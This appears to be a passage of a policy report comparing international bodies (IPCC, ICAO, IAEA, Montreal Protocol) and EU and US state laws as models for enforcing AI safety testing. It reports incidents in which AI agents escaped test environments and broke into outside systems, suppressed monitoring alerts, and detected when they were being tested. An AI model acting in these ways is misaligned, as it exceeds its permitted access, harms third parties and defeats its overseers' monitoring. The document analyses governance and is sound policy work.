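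About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and that negotiators then spent hours overnight discussing a handful of words. All 128 member states have to agree, so any one can block a decision. Brazil, one of seven countries that had proposed treaty negotiations, was frustrated. "Diplomats are very slow," its ambassador told reporters, as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The meeting's Swiss chair thought any agreement was a significant achievement in such a divided world.

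The IPCC is a fairer comparison with a standards committee than the weapons talks are, because its governments are arguing about when scientists should finish a report. In the weapons talks, governments were deciding whether to restrict their own armies, which no group of engineers could have settled for them. In October 2026 the IPCC's governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a schedule for the next major assessment, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The deadlock had lasted nearly three years, according to Varadhan's *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (2026).

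*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan 2026) lists four proposed schedules, which would finish the three main volumes between September 2028 and July 2029. Governments had argued for almost three years over this ten-month difference because only the earlier dates would let the reports feed into the next official review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Opponents argued that the earlier dates gave the authors less than three years and tied science to politics. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but left the schedule unsettled (Basu 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

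Expert bodies can be just as slow, as JTC 21 has been in Europe. Governments can also move quickly when few parties need to agree, as the American agencies did with their framework for hacking tests. The delay in Geneva comes more from needing 128 states to agree than from the diplomats themselves. A vote would be faster, but the outvoted states might refuse to take part.

Governments could avoid some of the delay by separating a limit from the method of testing it. They might write "below 10 percent" into an agreement and let specialists revise an annex that sets how many attempts the model gets and which tools it must have. They would have to agree in advance not to reopen the annex whenever a result embarrassed them.

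### Openness to checking

An engineer who objects to a test has to give a reason that others can examine, while a diplomat may be following instructions from the capital that colleagues seldom see. IPCC authors must answer every comment in two rounds of outside review before governments meet to approve the summary. At the approval session, the contact groups meet behind closed doors, and governments prefer to have their reservations recorded in the minutes rather than be named in the summary. De Pryck describes the approved text as a "black box" that hides the disagreements behind it. If governments cut a test from 50 attempts to 10 in closed talks, a statistician could criticise the number but might never learn why they had chosen it.

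The written record at least allows researchers to look for bias, including among experts. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examined government comments on the draft of the IPCC's 2022 summary on reducing emissions. Authors were more likely to accept a comment when they worked in the country that sent it, and the resulting changes were substantial. Crippa and Bayer found no such favouritism among authors who were government officials, which is evidence against direct orders from ministries as the cause. They attribute the bias to career incentives, because governments hand out research money and prestigious appointments.

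Crippa and Bayer also surveyed 225 IPCC authors, asking them to judge comments with randomly varied countries of origin. The favouritism disappeared. They suggest this happened because each person decided without a team to share responsibility or a full report to cite in defence. Another possible explanation is that people are more careful in a survey. If Crippa and Bayer are right, standards bodies could reduce bias with little effort by recording who accepted each change and why. The United States Studies Centre similarly recommends that ISO and IEC publish votes, proposals and contributions where possible.

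Bargaining is only one cause of secrecy. A committee of specialists, with no diplomats involved, accepted two unexplained constants from the NSA for the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. A single government kept the American framework for hacking tests unpublished. Closed meetings also make it easier for delegates to abandon weak positions, because nobody at home is watching. Negotiators could still meet in private and publish their reasons afterwards, as judges do.

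### Unrelated trades

A foreign ministry deals with tariffs, export controls and security as well as AI, and can offer a concession on any of them in return for a change to a standard. Suppose one government wants a test with 50 attempts, but wants a licence to import advanced chips much more. Another government, whose country makes those chips, wants a test with 10 attempts because its AI companies are in a hurry. If they trade the licence for the shorter test, both get what they value more. But the test now rules out only success rates above 26 percent instead of 6 percent, and people in other countries bear the extra risk from a deal they had no part in.

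Governments do shape technical text to suit other negotiations. In a follow-up reproduced in Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, Stavins wrote that delegates cut his section because it clashed with their national interests in the climate talks, not because they doubted its scientific validity. *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025) uses written comments to the IPCC to model such interventions and links them to national interests. In these cases the other negotiation was also about climate change, whereas China's 2004 retreat on its Wi-Fi encryption rule came in trade talks, alongside promises on intellectual property.

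There is no clear case yet of a government trading a clause of an AI safety standard for concessions on tariffs or chip exports. Such a trade is plausible because the same officials in Washington and Beijing often deal with both AI and chip exports.

Trades can also improve a standard. A government that sees little benefit in strict tests, and might otherwise refuse them, could accept them in return for money, training or access to a market, and the standard would then cover more of the world. Engineers trade objections too, but they usually have only technical points to exchange, so other engineers can recognise a bad trade from the text. If governments shorten a hacking test in exchange for a chip licence, a statistician looking at the test would see no sign of the trade.

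Officials can give experts some protection by deciding beforehand which subjects they may discuss. The United States Studies Centre recommends clearer instructions for technical experts who work on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It also recommends closer links between standards bodies and security officials that leave the experts independent. After the Huawei listing, vague export rules kept American engineers silent in 5G meetings, so clear limits might let them say more.

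### Whom the experts represent

Experts are not always neutral, although the comparison so far has treated them as if they were. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli showed in *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that private standard-setting produces winners and losers. A firm whose product already matches a new international standard gains, while its rival has to pay for a redesign. Companies therefore send people to the committees to protect their interests as well as to share knowledge.

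Büthe and Mattli surveyed companies about ISO, IEC and the private board that writes international accounting standards. They found that, to win, companies needed early warning of a proposal and a national organisation that could present a single position, as well as money and technical skill. European firms did better than American ones in ISO and IEC because most European countries had one central standards body that passed on information promptly. American firms had to deal with many competing organisations and often learned of a proposal too late. In accounting, where the United States had one dominant body, the Americans had the advantage.

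The people present at an AI standards committee may reach honest consensus on a draft that the best-organised participants wrote before the others knew about it. People whom a model might harm rarely have an organisation that can send anyone to the committee.

Critics say companies dominate the European work on AI standards. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* puts the corporate share of the standards committee, JTC 21, at over half, including staff of Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, but the committee's own questionnaire suggested otherwise.

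If diplomats replaced such a committee, the companies would lobby their governments instead, and governments often want to help them. In 1987, for example, France and Germany held out for a mobile phone design that a French manufacturer was promoting. A standards body can limit corporate influence more directly by publishing who its experts work for and paying for the participation of people who have no employer to fund them.

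### Who should choose the limit

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known explanation of why governments listen to experts. In a 1992 article he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of judging evidence and a practical aim. He argued that governments turn to these networks when a subject is so uncertain that governments don't know what their own interests are. Haas had earlier studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean. Algeria at first suspected that pollution controls would hold back its industry, but it came to support the cleanup after marine scientists and environmental specialists gained influence inside its government.

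AI testers meet only part of this definition, because they agree far more about methods than about how much risk is tolerable. On Haas's account, they have a strong claim to decide how many attempts are needed to test a 10 percent limit, but a much weaker claim to set the limit at 10 percent.

The democratic objection to expert rule is that unelected statisticians make this second choice, which depends on values. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* accepts some delegation, citing central banking as a precedent. It proposes to judge standards bodies by whether their experts are free of vested interests, reason soundly from a broad range of expertise, and keep to a role that suits a democracy. The work might be divided as it is in central banking, where a legislature typically tells the bank to keep prices stable and the bank decides what interest rate will do it.

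For an AI test, a legislature could set the 10 percent limit and the 95 percent confidence level, and specialists could then work out the test. The legislature would still have to choose between tests that meet the limit equally well. Developers could make 29 attempts and allow no successes, or make 46 and allow one. A model with a true success rate of 2 percent would pass the shorter test about 56 percent of the time and the longer one about 77 percent of the time. The longer test costs more but delays fewer acceptable models. Specialists can calculate these figures, but whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on who pays and who benefits from an earlier release.

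The objection that experts are remote from voters also applies to diplomats negotiating in closed contact groups, and many governments in the UN and WAICO don't hold free elections. A parliament that debates the limit in public has a better claim to set it than either a standards committee or a treaty conference.

Politicians may also prefer not to set a limit, and the shared thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul never appeared. Until someone with a mandate sets one, the people who run the tests have to pick a limit themselves, and most of them still work for the companies whose models they test.

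## What governments can enforce that expert bodies cannot

An AI developer that picks a strict limit for its models may lose customers to a rival that picks a loose one. A developer can also gain by skipping a safety test, unlike a manufacturer that ignores an internet protocol.

Suppose two developers each expect to earn $1 billion from a new model. A proper test costs $200 million in staff and delay. If only one company skips it, that company launches first and takes $300 million of the other's earnings. Each untested model also brings a risk of an accident that would frighten customers away from both companies, and this risk costs each company $300 million on average.

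| What the companies do | Earnings without a penalty | Earnings with an expected penalty of 3 for skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 |
| A tests, B skips | A 2, B 10 | A 2, B 7 |
| A skips, B tests | A 10, B 2 | A 7, B 2 |
| Both skip | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 1 |

Without a penalty, each company earns 2 more by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and earn 4, although they would earn 8 if both tested. With the penalty, each does better by testing. The table leaves out the harm an accident would do to everybody else, which is the main reason to want the test.

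The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and here it has to exceed $200 million. If inspectors catch one skipped test in five, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. No standards body can impose a fine that large or send the inspectors.

The figures are invented, and real companies also worry about their reputations and their staff. Two companies that could watch each other might keep testing for years without a regulator, because each would know the other could retaliate. But outsiders can't easily see a skipped test. OpenAI has warned that it might adjust its requirements in response to a less careful rival, as one would expect from a company that fears the outcome in the second row of the table.

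### Aviation, nuclear material and ozone

Governments already enforce technical rules in several fields where one country's shortcut endangers others.

| Arrangement | Who writes the technical content | Who decides | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation standards | Panels of specialists and a commission of aviation experts | A council of states, by a two-thirds vote | National regulators inspect airlines; the UN aviation agency audits the regulators |
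| Nuclear safeguards | Staff of the UN-linked atomic energy agency and outside advisers | States, by treaty, and the agency's board | The agency's inspectors |
| Nuclear safety standards | Committees of national specialists | The agency's board, or its director general for detailed guides | National regulators; the agency reviews plants by invitation |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Panels of scientists and engineers advise on limits | The member states | States report their own figures; scientists measure the air |

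The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot fine an airline. Its standards have force because the 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to accept one another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, provided the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. If a country falls short, others can restrict its airlines.

The United States began checking foreign regulators against ICAO's standards in 1992, after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel over Long Island and 73 people died. Airlines from a country that fails the check may not add routes to the United States. ICAO started its own compulsory audits in 1999. In early 2015 it found serious gaps in Thailand's oversight, and Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The United States downgraded Thailand that December. The Thai government set up a new regulator and re-examined its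 airlines, and ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017. A government would probably not have done this so quickly on the advice of a committee of engineers.

Fatal accidents per flight have fallen for decades, but aircraft and training improved over the same years, so it is unknown how much the audits contributed. Mutual recognition can also spread one regulator's mistake. Other countries largely relied on the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it in 2019.

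The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs both a binding system and an advisory one. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must let the agency verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they have aimed for a 90 percent chance of detecting diversion where the risk is greatest.

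Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A government that wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty four. If inspectors open *n* containers at random, the chance that they miss all four is

(100 − *n*)(99 − *n*)(98 − *n*)(97 − *n*) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97)

Inspectors have to open 44 containers to bring the chance of missing diverted nuclear material below 10 percent. Specialists worked out the method, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges governments to let the inspectors in. If the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

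Inspectors have done better at detecting violations than governments have at stopping them. In 1992 the agency's laboratory analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused further access, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, though, inspectors visited only declared sites and missed a secret programme that was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each country chooses whether to join.

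The IAEA's safety standards for reactors are mostly advisory, though many countries base their own rules on them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed some binding requirements for limiting radioactive releases, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration without legal force. They had accepted inspections to detect weapons work, but not to check the safety of their power stations, even though fallout crosses borders. Governments might treat AI the same way, and agree to inspections for weapons work long before they accept inspections to prevent accidents.

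The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these arrangements. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Expert panels then reported on the damage and on how quickly industry could switch to substitutes. In 1990 governments decided to phase CFCs out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996. Tighter limits on chemicals the treaty already covers bind every member without another ratification, so governments could update the limits as the science advanced.

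Members of the Montreal Protocol could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Most governments were therefore better off joining than refusing, which reverses the incentives in the payoff table. Agreement was also easier because a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs and expected to sell the substitutes.

Even so, countries' own reports missed a serious violation. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers had been using the chemical illegally. Emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down. This kind of monitoring could not detect a skipped AI test, which leaves no traces for a laboratory on another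 continent to measure.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has had powers of this kind over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million. If skipping a test is worth $200 million, as in the payoff table, that maximum fine deters the company only if it thinks its chance of being caught is more than one in three.

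The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models got additional questions. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and had found the office very cooperative before August.

The office soon used these powers after two of the summer's incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring such a request or answering it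 falsely.

The companies may have a good defence. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because the Act exempts research and development on models that are not yet on the market. Lawyers told the press that this exemption puts testing outside the Act. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that it does not cover an agent that attacked another company's servers. If the lawyers are right, the office can regulate a model once it is on sale but not during testing, when the damage was done.

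In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk reports that campaigners wanted the office to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market. The Commission had not announced any fines by then.

The office has some expertise. In the spring, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A simple majority of the panel can send the Commission an alert about a model, and the Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the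 model or require changes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The panel held a special meeting on the loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. Officials decide whether to act, but they would find it awkward to ignore a danger the experts had raised.

### Laws in three American states

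California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models while Congress has not. All three apply their heaviest duties to large developers.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
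| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Legislators did not write any test into these laws. California requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, names none of these standards. A company that turns to ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework must still decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable.

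Illinois copied the clause, and both states can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that companies could previously drop without consequence, and a company that changes its framework has to publish its reasons within 30 days. But it also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. If a developer promises 300 attempts on each network and makes 200, the attorney general has an easy case. If it promises "appropriate testing", the attorney general has almost no case, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to take the numbers out.

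New York may be able to fix this. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the first version of the state's law imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed in March 2026, brought the law closer to California's. It also lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office could set a minimum number of attempts or require every developer to report its results in the same form.

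Illinois instead regulates who does the checking. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to require an annual independent audit. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final act, bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor must have staff who understand frontier model safety, and the developer must publish the report with only limited redactions. These terms are much stricter than those of the White House Accord, which leaves independence undefined. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from self-reporting to verification. However, the auditor will mostly verify that a company followed a framework the company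 wrote itself.

The fines are small. The laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. New York's legislature had wanted fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Even a $30 million fine would not change the developer's choice in the payoff table, where skipping a test is worth $200 million, unless fines for multiple violations added up or the publicity hurt more than the fine.

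Companies have objected for years to a patchwork of state laws, and Levi's firm, Skadden, describes the Illinois act as adding to one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same three laws as a de facto national standard, because they are so similar and developers sell everywhere. The second view seems more accurate for now, though a federal law could override all three. The Illinois act already lets a developer comply through a federal rule instead, if that rule has equivalent reporting duties and requires independent audits.

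### California against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the risky practices. Such an order could cost the company far more than the fines in the state's AI law.

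The AI law might not have covered the break-in anyway. The incidents it requires companies to report are mainly events that cause death or injury, or that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore meet the reporting requirement without mentioning a break-in at another firm.

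OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents", so the problem is not confined to one company. American courts have not always accepted common practice as a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, tugboat owners lost barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. They argued that most tugs carried no radio, but the judges held them liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The case did not involve a nuisance claim, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests how a judge might answer OpenAI.

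Without an agreed standard, the judge will have to decide which safeguards are adequate from the testimony of experts hired by each side. A published standard for isolating a model during tests would make the case simpler for both, because OpenAI could show that it had complied or the state could show that it had not.

Bonta's complaint also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Companies may conclude that such disclosures are risky. Aviation regulators faced this problem long ago, and ICAO's rules keep accident investigations separate from proceedings that assign blame so that pilots and airlines will speak openly. California keeps incident reports out of public records, which shields companies from journalists but not from the attorney general. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded more transparency from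 OpenAI, but a company is less likely to be open if it expects its answers to be used in a lawsuit.

### Is there anything precise to enforce?

An IAEA inspector can measure plutonium in kilograms, and a customs officer can look up a chemical on the Montreal Protocol's list. The most precise figure in the California and Illinois laws is the computing threshold for a frontier model, more than 10^26 operations in training. This is fairly easy to verify from a company's records, but it measures the model's size rather than its capabilities. Legislators chose it because they can apply it before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

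Earlier mandates suggest that governments should be careful about requiring a standard before it has been tested. GOSIP forced American agencies to specify networking products that hardly existed. Companies adopted AES willingly because cryptographers had spent years attacking it in public. If the AI Office fined a company today for setting its risk limits too loosely under the EU's Code of Practice, the Office would have to defend its own view of acceptable risk in court without a harmonised standard to cite.

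Regulators could start with the points on which testers already agree, and require every developer to state how many attempts it made, whether the safeguards were on, what tools the model had and whether anyone read the transcripts. With this information, a regulator could work out how much each result proved and compare companies. Disclosure would cost companies little if they had tested properly, but would embarrass them if they hadn't. Governments could then use comparable results when arguing about the limit.

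### How enforcement can go wrong

A figure is hard to change once a legal system depends on it. The IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as its threshold since the 1970s, although the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less. Lowering the figure would mean more inspections, which governments would have to pay for. AI tests go out of date much faster than bomb physics. If a legislature had written the school maths test from the institutes' first joint exercise into law, companies would still have to pay to run it, even though every good model would now pass.

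ICAO and the Montreal Protocol avoid most of this trouble by letting members update technical limits without renegotiating the treaty. California's law moves modestly in the same direction. From January 2027, a state department must review the definition of a frontier model every year, but only the legislature can change it.

Companies also learn to pass tests without meeting the standard. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a difference that university researchers had exposed by measuring emissions while driving. The penalties eventually cost Volkswagen more than $30 billion, but the prospect of a large fine had not deterred the company, probably because it thought it was unlikely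 to be caught.

An AI developer might not have to cheat deliberately, because models can already sometimes detect that they are being tested. Training a model to do well on a regulator's test may also train it to detect when the regulator is testing it. Inspectors would need new test material, and they would need to observe models in ordinary use, as the researchers did with the cars.

### An inspectorate for AI

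OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the IAEA, and António Guterres welcomed the idea soon afterwards. The most detailed plan comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a Cambridge researcher's proposal that builds up from national rules:

1. A developer tells its government before a large training run, and later has to make a written case that the run is acceptably safe.
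2. Operators of the largest data centres report how their chips are being used, and auditors check the reports.
3. Independent testers evaluate the model before release.
4. An international agency checks that each country's rules meet a common level.
5. Only countries that pass may import the most advanced AI chips.

The last step supplies the penalty, and Belfield argues that chips suit this role even better than nuclear equipment does. Many stages of the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the main controlled nuclear goods. One proposed check sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with a secret training run won't solve it in time, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip was computing. If a tenth of a data centre's chips were secretly in use, puzzles sent to 29 of them would find at least one such chip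 about 95 percent of the time. The check can't find an undeclared data centre, and Iraq hid its nuclear programme in undeclared facilities.

Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if developers no longer needed enormous numbers of chips in one place. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in 2023 that the IAEA was a poor template for AI. AI has no equivalent of plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them in hours, and inspectors cannot count the copies.

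The politics may be even harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and exempted them from compulsory inspection. A comparable bargain for AI would exempt the United States and China, where most frontier models are developed. Without that exemption, each would have to admit inspectors to laboratories whose models its own military may use. China would also see chip controls run by the United States and its allies as no different from the existing export restrictions, and it has strong reasons to make its own chips instead.

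Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, modeled on ICAO. An international body would certify governments rather than companies, by auditing whether their rules and inspections met agreed standards. Countries would then refuse imports containing AI from any country whose government was not certified. Foreign inspectors would not need to see a company's model weights. But a country would have to be willing to give up American or Chinese AI, which is a much bigger sacrifice than refusing extra flights from Bangkok.

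The EU is the most likely to try to enforce AI safety standards, because it already has the legal power to keep a model off a market that matters to developers. It could do so without a treaty, as Japan and South Korea did when they stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. But Japan and South Korea acted on an audit against published ICAO standards, and the European Commission has not yet published a test that a model must pass.
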